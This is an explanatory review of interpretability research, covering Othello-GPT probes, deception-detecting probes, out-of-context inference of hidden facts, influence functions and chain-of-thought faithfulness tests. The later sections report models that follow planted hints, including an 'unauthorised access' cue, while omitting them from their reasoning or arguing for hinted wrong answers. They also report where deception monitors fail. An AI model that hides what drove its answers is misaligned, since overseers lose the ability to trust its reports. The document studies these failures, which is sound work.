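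| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe could tell fairly well where phrases began, yet BERT predicted words just as accurately without this information. When Elazar and colleagues hid from BERT the word it had to predict, as Google had done in training, removing the starts of phrases reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Across the six properties in the study, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property harmed BERT's predictions.

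These deletions were in the last layer, so BERT may already have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as the researchers suggest. The method can also remove too much. For the 45 parts of speech, it deleted 585 directions from activations of 768 numbers, and deleting 585 random directions caused almost half as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the procedure with two newer removal methods and found that both gave clearer results than the original.

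Editing Othello-GPT's board representation was a more demanding test than deleting it, because the edits made the model predict the moves that were legal on the edited board. Damage after a deletion would show only that something useful was gone.

### A board or a set of local rules

The edits still leave open whether Othello-GPT represents a complete board or something that usually correlates with one. To predict legal moves, it needs to represent only the squares that affect them, and very different boards can have the same legal moves.

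*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested both versions of Othello-GPT on unfamiliar games by replacing some of their moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games continued to play almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Yet nonlinear probes had read over 90% of the squares correctly from the championship version too. So a model may be unable to follow an unfamiliar game even when probes can recover most of the board from it.

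Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, argue that models do learn the board. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that, with enough data, they could match representations of positions across models with up to 99% accuracy, even without examples of matching pairs. This shows that the models learn similar things, but those could be the same shortcuts. The models also made more errors when they had to produce two moves in a row. For those trained on all the random games, error rates rose from below 0.1% to between 3% and 6%.

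Other researchers have found many local rules in Othello-GPT. The model has only eight layers and games can last 60 moves, so it can't update the board one move at a time in a single pass, as a person would, and needs shortcuts. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron in an early layer that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule doesn't depend on who owned those discs, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

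Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron is. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then deleted the neurons whose rules matched one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a certain diagonal line of discs. For squares away from the centre, the deletion cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% where a different pattern did. The neurons that follow these rules therefore affect the network's predictions, but in most cases other parts of the network still supported the move.

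These rules are compatible with an internal board, because many of them depend on whether particular squares are mine, yours or empty. The model seems to use local rules both to work out the board and to find legal moves on it. But in positions from about the middle of the game onwards, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, more often towards the end. Edits to the internal board still changed the moves in late positions, so the model probably uses the board alongside some simpler method.

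Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give the best evidence that the board is incomplete. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained models on a few examples. A model that relies on the board should then give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their Othello transformer scored 0.70 on this test and an untrained network scored 0.71. The transformer was also worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84), and it confused two boards more often when they had the same legal moves.

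They also trained another type of model, called Mamba, to output the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such models often recover only "enough of" the board to find legal moves. These tests measure what a model learns from further training and don't directly measure what it uses during a game, so they don't contradict the edits. But they count against the idea that Othello-GPT has a complete board it can use for any purpose.

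The model doesn't follow the rules perfectly either. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58, although its single most likely move is almost always legal. They also tried to detect illegal moves without training a probe, by measuring how far the activation shifts from one move to the next. This gave an AUROC of about 0.68, or 0.75 with features from a sparse autoencoder. They have not yet tested whether these shifts cause illegal moves.

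### Probes on language models

Researchers now use probes to monitor language models, partly because a model can use information it doesn't report. Google has added probes to its deployed Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Researchers can't find the true label by replaying a conversation, as they can with an Othello game, so they train these probes on examples they have constructed. A probe may then detect something that distinguishes those examples but has little to do with the property it is meant to detect.

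*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how large this problem can be for probes that detect deception. Each pair of training examples had identical answers but different instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be deceptive. On new examples of the same kind, three of the five probes had a perfect AUROC of 1.000. On two other datasets combined, the best probe scored 0.722, meaning it rated an honest example as more deceptive than a deceptive one in about 28% of comparisons. Another probe fell from 0.996 on the familiar kind of example to 0.571 on these datasets.

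Nearly all of this failure came from the second of the two new datasets. In the first, the examples again differed in their instructions but had identical answers, and the best probe scored 0.992. In the second, which involved role-playing, the deception was in the answers, and no probe scored above 0.706. The probes may therefore have learned to detect an instruction to deceive rather than deception in general. Model size might matter too. A probe that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.964 on the role-playing data.

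Other work supports the first explanation. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of instructions in the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well deception probes performed. Their best general-purpose probe raised the AUROC by only 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact raised it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception concern them and train a probe for each.

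A probe can also stop working within a single conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examines directions that separate true statements from false ones. Statements that the model represented as factual at the start could later be represented as non-factual, and vice versa. This mostly affected statements related to the conversation, while general facts were still represented as factual. Pushing the activations along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. Tests of a probe should therefore include long conversations as well as new topics, and a test on general facts alone could miss the problem.

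## Inferring a hidden city from scattered training documents

Othello-GPT worked out the board from moves that were in its input. A language model can also draw a conclusion from documents it saw only in training, even if none of them states that conclusion. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of short documents about places with names like "City 50337". Each document gave one distance or direction, for instance that City 50337 is 11,800 kilometres from Santiago. No document identified City 50337 as Paris, but the model could often name the city when asked.

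They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model has to combine many observations, and out of context because none of them is in the prompt. The model also answered without writing out any reasoning.

### How distances identify a city

A city 5,800 km from New York lies somewhere on a circle around New York. If it is also 6,000 km from Kinshasa, it lies on a second circle, which crosses the first at two points, one near Paris and the other in the Atlantic off north-eastern Brazil. The distance to Santiago distinguishes the two, because Paris is about 11,600 km from Santiago and the point off Brazil is only about 4,900 km away.

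Treutlein and colleagues added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance in the training data, rounded the result to the nearest hundred and sometimes converted it to miles. They also left out known cities within 2,000 km of the hidden one, since a very close city would have revealed the answer. They used about 5,000 documents for each of five hidden cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The instructions stated that the codes stood for real cities, so the model only had to work out which ones.

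Ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time on average. When the researchers asked for a common food in the city and offered four dishes from nearby countries as alternatives, the models gave the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. To answer that question, a model has to get from the code to the country and then to its food without writing out the steps.

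A model might say "Paris" whenever it is asked about an unknown city, so the researchers needed baselines. For free answers, they measured how often the model gave the same name when asked about any of the codes. For multiple-choice questions, they used the model without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models did better than both baselines.

The failures show that the models relied on more than geometry. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing it from a small French city. Treutlein and colleagues therefore chose large, famous cities for the main experiment, and the 56% would probably have been lower for randomly chosen places.

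### The other tasks

The study had five tasks in all.

| Task | What one document contains | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction | Which city a code stands for | Right name 56% of the time |
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Above baseline on the direction of the bias, poor on its size |
| Functions | A coded function's output for an input | The function's definition | Right for most simple functions |
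| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two functions | Which two functions are in use | Poor, but above baseline |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | The value of each variable | 80% probability on the right value |

The coin task needs the most documents. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with at least 90% reliability, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. All the models preferred the answer 80%, but those trained on the 80% coins preferred it more strongly. From the strength of this preference, the researchers could correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The models also overestimated the bias, giving a probability of over 90% to the more likely side of an 80% coin.

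In the function task, a model correctly defined x − 1 about 65% of the time but almost never x + 5, which it often defined as x + 2 or x + 3. Yet in a separate run with larger constants, it could define x + 883. Treutlein and colleagues could not explain such differences. The mixture task tested whether a model needs a name, such as "City 50337", to attach its conclusion to. Without one, results were much weaker but still above the baseline. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks the researchers tried with both.

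The researchers also put up to 200 of the training examples directly in the prompt of the original GPT-3.5 and asked the same questions, again without written reasoning. This essentially failed on the city, coin and parity tasks. The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning used far more examples, but going from 10 examples to 200 in the prompt made little difference. The original model couldn't work out the city from 200 distances in its prompt, so the fine-tuned model more likely worked it out during training than by recalling the distances when asked.

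### Conclusion, evidence and route

An explanation of the answer "Paris" could give the conclusion behind it (City 50337 is Paris), the evidence for that conclusion (the documents that led the model to it) or the process that connects them (how training turned the documents into an answer). Treutlein and colleagues tested only whether the model could state the conclusion.

The model's answer would be hard to interpret if it were asked for its evidence. A fine-tuned model could estimate distances to cities that were not in its training data, with a typical error of 283 km. If it justified "Paris" by citing a distance from Nairobi, it might have learned that distance from a document or worked it out after concluding that the city was Paris. Hinton and his co-authors pointed out that such networks have no sharp line between remembering and reconstructing.

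Researchers partly understand how one open model makes these inferences. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks with Google's Gemma 3 12B. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra tables of weights. With the tables in a single layer, they recorded what these added to the activations on a training example and on an unrelated passage about naval history. The additions nearly all lay along the same line. Fine-tuning had mostly produced a steering vector, a fixed direction that changes the model's behaviour when added to the activations.

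Wang and colleagues then trained steering vectors directly, adding each one only where the code name appeared, and these also let the model answer questions about the hidden function or city. They suggest that the model already represents the real city and that training finds a direction that activates this representation. If so, training on thousands of distances would produce a single direction, and the model could answer a question about the city's food without using the distances again.

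This account has gaps. In the function task, the learned vectors had little in common with the obvious candidate, the difference between the activations for the real function and for its code name. Retraining from a different random start also gave quite different vectors. The logit lens's top tokens for the Tokyo vector included "teger", "URI" and "engender", which are unrelated to Tokyo. With LoRA in every layer, Gemma almost completely failed the city and function tests, perhaps because it fitted the training examples too closely. Even where the vector works, it shows where the conclusion is stored but not how training combined the distances to find it.

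### Models that describe their own dispositions

The hidden fact can also be about the model itself. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices between a risky and a safe option, always rewarding the same kind of choice without ever labelling it risky or safe. The models trained on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking when asked about their attitude to risk. Researchers call this behavioural self-awareness.

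*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. When a model was trained on risky choices, all its answers to the test questions matched the learned behaviour. When it was trained on code with security flaws, 85% did. In the third experiment, the model learned to get another player to say a secret word without using it, and 56% or 66% of its answers fitted the game, depending on the word. These figures are for the smallest possible LoRA, applied to one layer. A much larger version did about as well on the first two tasks and somewhat better on the third.

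It is less clear how the models do this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the result requires privileged access, and cites related work in which models reported learned decision weights. But in Bozoukov and colleagues' experiments, a single steering vector reproduced nearly all of the effect, which allows a simpler explanation. A direction that represents risk could make both risky choices and the word "risky" more likely. The model's self-description would then be true even though the model had not observed anything about itself.

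The directions for risky choices and insecure code were also almost unrelated. Applying one task's direction to the other produced matching self-descriptions only 10–22% of the time, so there was no sign of a general ability shared by both tasks. Whichever explanation is right, these models stated a conclusion about themselves, and the experiments did not test which training examples led to it.

### Out-of-context abduction

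Abduction means inferring the best explanation for an observation, such as concluding that it rained because the lawn is wet. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether models can do this when they know the possible explanations only from training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data included no examples of the chatbots' answers.

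The researchers then showed each model a conversation in one of these styles, as if it were the model's own, and asked for its name. After one or more German answers, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. With no examples, it did so 49% of the time, so the German answers explain only part of the result. GPT-4o did not identify the other two chatbots, and vowel-heavy answers made it less likely to say "Axolotl". GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

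Imran and colleagues propose two routes. The model may infer the description "answers in German" from the conversation and then look up which chatbot fits it, which would be another case of joining two steps silently. Or training may have placed the name and the description close together in the activations, so that German text activates both. Asking which chatbot would *not* have given these answers could help to distinguish the two routes, because Imran and colleagues expect only the first to work for that question.

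In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds, each on answers with more words beginning with vowels than the last. The version already trained on the descriptions used such words half the time after four rounds, while an ordinary GPT-4o took all seven to reach that level. The descriptions seem to have made the behaviour easier to learn. But the model called itself Axolotl most often after the second round, before this advantage appeared, and less often later, so the name it gave itself is a poor guide to what was helping it learn.

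### Influence functions

A model's answer can include a conclusion without identifying its sources, so researchers look for them without relying on the model's own account. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to an answer. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without one document and see how the answer changes. Doing this for every document would take a separate training run for each one.

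Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted for neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

z is a training document, and q is a question with its answer. L is the loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model gives the text a higher probability. The gradient ∇L(z) has one number for each weight, showing how quickly the loss on the document changes as that weight increases, and ∇L(q) does the same for the answer. The Hessian, H, is a table showing how these gradients change as the weights change, averaged over the training data. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's gradient into a shift in the weights. The ᵀ means that this shift and ∇L(q) are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up.

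With n training documents, removing document z changes the weights by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/n and the loss on the answer by about influence(z, q)/n. A positive influence means the document helped lower that loss.

Suppose a model has one weight, the slopes are 2 for the answer and 3 for the document, and H is 6. The influence is 2 × 3 / 6 = 1, so with 1,000 documents, removing this one would raise the loss by about 0.001. If H were 60, the influence would be only 0.1, because the rest of the data would keep the weight closer to its current value.

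The Hessian is the main computational burden. For a model with 8 billion weights, it has 64 billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. Researchers therefore approximate it, for example by treating each layer separately, or leave it out altogether. They still need a gradient for every document they want to score.

The estimate is also fragile. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula assumes training ended at a minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training large models before that, and the loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. Common repairs make the calculation possible but change what it estimates. Random choices in training, such as the order of the documents, can also change the effect of removing a document.

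### Checking influence by retraining

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations by working backwards through every step of a training run. It fixes all the random choices to estimate how this particular model would have turned out with different data. To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B on instruction-following examples, then retrained it repeatedly, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the examples. The predicted losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

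Influence can therefore be calculated accurately for a language model of moderate size. But each answer requires a separate pass back through the whole training run, which takes about as much computation as training. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* by estimating the influences on many answers from a smaller number of passes. They tested the method on a language model with 92 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. For larger models, researchers still usually use approximations that take less computation, although *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the real effects of removing or reweighting examples.

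MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their individual influences. In the test, each group contained 1% of the data. A good prediction for a group that size doesn't mean that any single example in it was the source of an answer.

### Why a short list of sources can mislead

A ranking of training documents by influence always has a top ten, even if those ten account for almost none of the answer. GPT-3.5 was trained on 5,045 documents about each hidden city. If they had all contributed equally, each would account for about 0.02% of the conclusion and the top ten for 0.2%. Calling those ten "the sources" would wrongly imply that the model needed them to reach the answer, since thousands of other distances also point to Paris.

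The documents are also redundant, as in the OR case. Every comparison appeared in five wordings, so removing one document would leave four with nearly the same information. Each document could have an influence close to zero even though the model would know nothing about City 50337 if the whole set were removed. Shapley values would give redundant documents credit, but calculating them directly requires retraining the model on many subsets.

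*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how repetition affects attribution. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents each fact came from. For a fact that appeared in N documents, they measured what share of those documents each attribution method ranked in its top N. As N rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 90% to below 10% for TRAK and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC, both common methods. The other gradient-based methods did badly at every N.

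Part of the problem comes from the usual loss. If the model gives a word probability p, the gradient for that word contains the factor 1 − p, which falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. A document can therefore get a low score because the model has learned its content well, and repetition probably makes this worse. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

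They also checked the first change by retraining on a different set of facts. Removing the documents that standard TRAK ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy by 8%, while removing those that the corrected version ranked highest reduced it by 40%. Both lists would have looked equally credible to a reader, but the second contained far more of the documents the model relied on.

Documents that influence a model's conclusion may not look like evidence for it. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that support certain facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They then studied the facts that a model learned only when it had these sentences. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, according to the method they found most consistent, 66% mentioned only one of the fact's two names and 19% mentioned both. Some were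 fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." This is partly because the method gives extra weight to very short texts. But sentences that mention only one name can also matter because they make the model more likely to guess that name.

Removing the supporting sentences reduced accuracy less than one might expect, from 20.5% to 17.3% among the facts with enough support in Wikipedia. Some answers improved, because removing "Warsaw" eliminated a wrong alternative to "Prague" in questions about the Czech Republic. A list of sentences that state the fact would not show such effects.

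It would be more informative to estimate the influence of whole groups of documents, report how much of the total influence a short list of documents covers, and check the estimate by retraining without the group. The hidden-city task would suit this test because its designers know which documents mention each code.

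## Whether written reasoning mentions a planted hint

A model's explanation is much easier to check when its answer depends on a single sentence that researchers put in the prompt than when it depends on thousands of training documents. In a hint-based test, researchers add a suggested answer to a question and see whether the model adopts it. If it does, they check whether the suggestion appears as a reason in the chain of thought.

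Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always A, and in another they suggested an answer directly. The models' answers shifted, and the models wrote plausible reasoning that did not mention the real cause. Most later studies test reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering.

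### How the test works

A typical test has four steps:

1. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question without a hint, and the model answers A.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to another option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep the case only if the model now answers C.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought and decides whether it credits the hint, meaning that it gives the hint as a reason for the answer.

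The result is a simple fraction:

acknowledgment rate = switches in which the reasoning credits the hint / all switches to the hinted option

If the hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000 and the reasoning cites it as an influence in 50 of those cases, the rate is 25%. Researchers add the hint to the text themselves, so when it changes an answer, they know one thing that influenced that answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses the test for this reason.

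Some answers would have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic, who ran the best-known version of the test in 2025, corrected for this by assuming that random changes are spread evenly over the other options. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 answers changed to one of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one. About 10 of the 200 changes to the hinted option were then probably random too. In general, the share of switches that the hint caused is

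1 − q / ((n − 2)p)

where p is the share of answers that switch to the hinted option (here 0.2), q is the share that switch to any other option (0.02) and n is the number of options (4). This gives 0.95. Dividing the original rate by 0.95 raises it from 25% to 26%, on the assumption that the reasoning never credits the hint when the change was random.

Researchers can also reduce the problem through their choice of questions. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints, on questions that the model first answered correctly. Its questions are open-ended, so a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

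### Early results for reasoning models

The Anthropic researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with six kinds of hint. Four were fairly neutral: someone's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, a mark beside the correct option in a series of worked examples, and invented metadata that contained the answer. The other two gave the model information it was not supposed to have, through either code for marking the answer or a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system.

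Anthropic reported that, averaged over the hint types, Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short explanations can't account for the omissions. Omissions also tended to be more common on harder questions.

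The researchers then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping that it would rely more on its written reasoning and therefore mention hints more often. The rate of mentions rose at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, they rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The model learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often argued for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's example, the question is what increases cancer risk, a hint points to fish, and the model explains at length why fish is correct.

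These questions were easy enough for the models to answer without writing anything down. Anthropic points out that on a harder task, a model might have to write down what it was using.

### Twelve open models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and in 69.7% of those they credited the hint in their reasoning. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size.

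R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the version of R1 may have changed and that the judge used a broader definition. As an example of the more explicit hints, Young's message about unauthorised access stated that someone had found the correct answer that way, while Anthropic's left the model to decide whether to use the information.

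Reasoning models produce a chain of thought, which users may never see, and a final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words related to the hint, using a slightly different set of 10,506 cases where the model had followed one.

| Where the hint words appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
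| Neither | 11.8% |

One question was about the percentage of Americans who consider it very important to have media free from government censorship. It included a hint that unauthorised access had revealed the answer to be B. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the unauthorised access in its chain of thought, but its final answer was only the letter "B". R1 cited the hint in its final answer. None of GPT-OSS-120B's final answers in 819 cases contained any of the hint words.

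The 55.4% figure overstates how often final answers mislead, because the models with the largest gaps usually gave only a single letter as their final answer, with no reasons. It is more serious when a final answer invents a reason, as R1's did in one question about diabetes. Its reasoning found medical support for option B, but its final answer defended the hinted option D with a biological explanation that had not appeared in the reasoning.

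The keyword search also makes the gap uncertain. Young counted "source" as a reference to the metadata hint and "consistent" as one to the model's earlier answer. Both words could easily appear in thousands of tokens of reasoning without referring to a hint, while a one-letter answer can't contain them. The search also misses paraphrases in either text.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The results also depend on how the reasoning is judged. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for set phrases, such as references to what the professor suggested, and found that 74.4% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint. The second passed the cases without such phrases to a panel of three language models, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the answer relied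 on the hint, and produced the 69.7% reported in *Lie to Me*.

| Hint | Phrases and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated marking system | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The methods' results differ most when the hint is a professor's opinion. A chain of thought may mention that the professor suggested B, then work through the chemistry and also arrive at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment because the text mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, because the text presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer.

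In this test, the stricter reading seems better. The model had given a different answer before it saw the hint, so a claim that it reached B independently is probably misleading. But someone monitoring the model for outside influence would still learn from the text that a professor had suggested B. The more lenient method may therefore be better for monitoring, even if it is worse for measuring faithfulness.

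Changing the method also changes the models' rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 with phrases and panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two methods, which this comparison contradicts.

A single score for R1 means little without the details of the test. James Chua and Owain Evans report in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that R1 described the influence of a cue, such as a professor's opinion, 59% of the time. Anthropic's figure was 39%, and Young's were 74.8% and 94.8%, depending on the judge.

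### Newer models and summarised reasoning

In documents published with its models in 2025, Anthropic said that newer versions of Claude used hints much less, and almost never in some settings, so these tests were no longer informative. Redwood Research checked this in 2026 by giving the six kinds of hint to ten Claude models and twenty others.

All thirty models still followed some hints. The newer Claude models followed them less often than the older ones, especially when the hints were wrong, but much more often than Anthropic's documents suggested. Of the wrong hints, the marking code had by far the largest effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This model also followed the marks in the worked examples to a wrong answer on 24% of the questions where it could have.

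Every model's reasoning credited wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference comes from the test's design. Redwood could count a right hint only on questions that the model had first answered wrongly, which left a few dozen questions for many models. Models can also get such questions right on a second try without a hint, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%.

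If this happens while a right hint is in the prompt, the test counts the new answer as a switch caused by the hint. The reasoning then looks unfaithful for leaving out a hint the model may not have used. The correction for chance doesn't solve this, because it assumes random changes are spread evenly over the options, while these changes all go to the hinted one. Redwood therefore asked each of these questions five times without a hint and dropped the roughly 41% that the model got right at least once. The median difference fell to 19 points, but all thirty models still showed a difference.

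The gap also remained, at about 21 points, when Redwood counted any mention of the hint, whether or not the answer relied on it. This matters because reliance is harder to judge when the hint is right, since sound reasoning leads to the same answer.

The GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models show only a summary of their chain of thought. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, a judge can't tell whether the original reasoning did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most of the others and rarely credited them, but their full reasoning may have mentioned the hints. Comparing right and wrong hints within one model is safer because both are summarized the same way, though it could still mislead if summaries drop right hints more often than wrong ones.

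Redwood could not reproduce Anthropic's original results for R1. The model followed wrong hints far less often than in 2025, and its reasoning credited them far more often. The higher crediting rate may be due to the choice of judge. When the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same texts, the rate was much lower than with Claude Opus 4.8 and close to Anthropic's published figure. Redwood got similar results from two companies that host R1, but could not explain why the model followed fewer hints.

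In one text on which the judges disagreed, an 87-year-old patient refused insulin. The marking code in the prompt accepted only option B, asking a court to appoint a guardian. R1 returned to the code several times in its reasoning but concluded that the hospital should respect her refusal, option C. It then answered B and argued for a guardian. Claude Opus 4.8 decided that the answer relied on the code, since R1's reasoning had favoured C. Claude 3 Opus decided that it did not, because the reasoning had argued against using the code.

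### Hints that agree with the model

Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found an even larger difference in how often the reasoning mentioned right and wrong hints. They gave the model 445 short logic puzzles about the order of objects, with a note, apparently from a developer, that the correct answer was A. R1's reasoning mentioned the note in 283 of the 299 puzzles where the note was wrong (94.6%), but in only 2 of the 146 where the note was right (1.4%).

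These figures are not comparable with the acknowledgment rates above, because they include answers that did not change. R1 solved all but one of the puzzles without a hint, so a correct hint could hardly change its answer, as with a second input in the OR system. Only 31 answers switched from the correct option to the hinted wrong one, and the reasoning mentioned the note in 30 of them, so R1 would have scored 97% by the usual method.

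Yet correct hints did affect what R1 wrote. Without a hint, its reasoning included a second check in 62.3% of the puzzles whose answer was A. With the developer's note, this fell to 45.2%, although the reasoning almost never mentioned the note. When the note was wrong, R1 wrote a second check in 99.7% of cases. Cornish and Rogers counted phrases such as "double-check", so they measured how often R1 wrote that it was checking. The underlying calculation may not have changed in the same way. The usual test would have missed the effect of the correct hints because the answers stayed the same.

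A wrong hint contradicts the model's own solution, which probably gives the model a conflict to work out in writing that a right hint would not. According to *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, mentioning a hint would often do little to help a model solve the kind of question these tests use. Open reasoning models tend to begin by summarising the prompt, and they regularly mention the hint there. Such a mention is weak evidence that the model relied on the hint, since the model may have summarised the rest of the prompt too.

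### Cues that arrive through tools

All these hints were in the prompt. A model working as an agent also uses tools (programs it can call) to read emails, notes and web pages, which can influence its answers too. Gema, Rajani and colleagues used cues about the user's preferences to test whether a hint's source matters (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies …*, 2026).

One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals which side the user probably favours. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The text was either a summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.

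Their judge looked for more than a mention. The chain of thought had to state a decision to adapt the answer to the user's preference. The share of all cases in which the model followed the preference without stating this decision is

F × (1 − V)

where F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision. If F is 50% and V is 40%, the model follows the preference without stating the decision in 30% of cases. A high V can therefore accompany many unstated decisions if the model follows most cues, and a low V matters little if it follows hardly any.

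All 15 open-weight models left the decision unstated more often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, by 3 to 21 percentage points depending on the model. They also left it unstated more often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. A second judge gave different absolute rates and ranked some models differently, but found the same overall pattern.

Part of this difference could come from answers that the cue did not influence. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but an answer can still match the user's preference by chance. In those cases, the model made no decision to follow the cue that its reasoning could mention. If cues from tools have less influence, a larger share of the matching answers will be chance matches. This would make the models look less open about cues from tools even if they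 were equally open about both kinds of cue.

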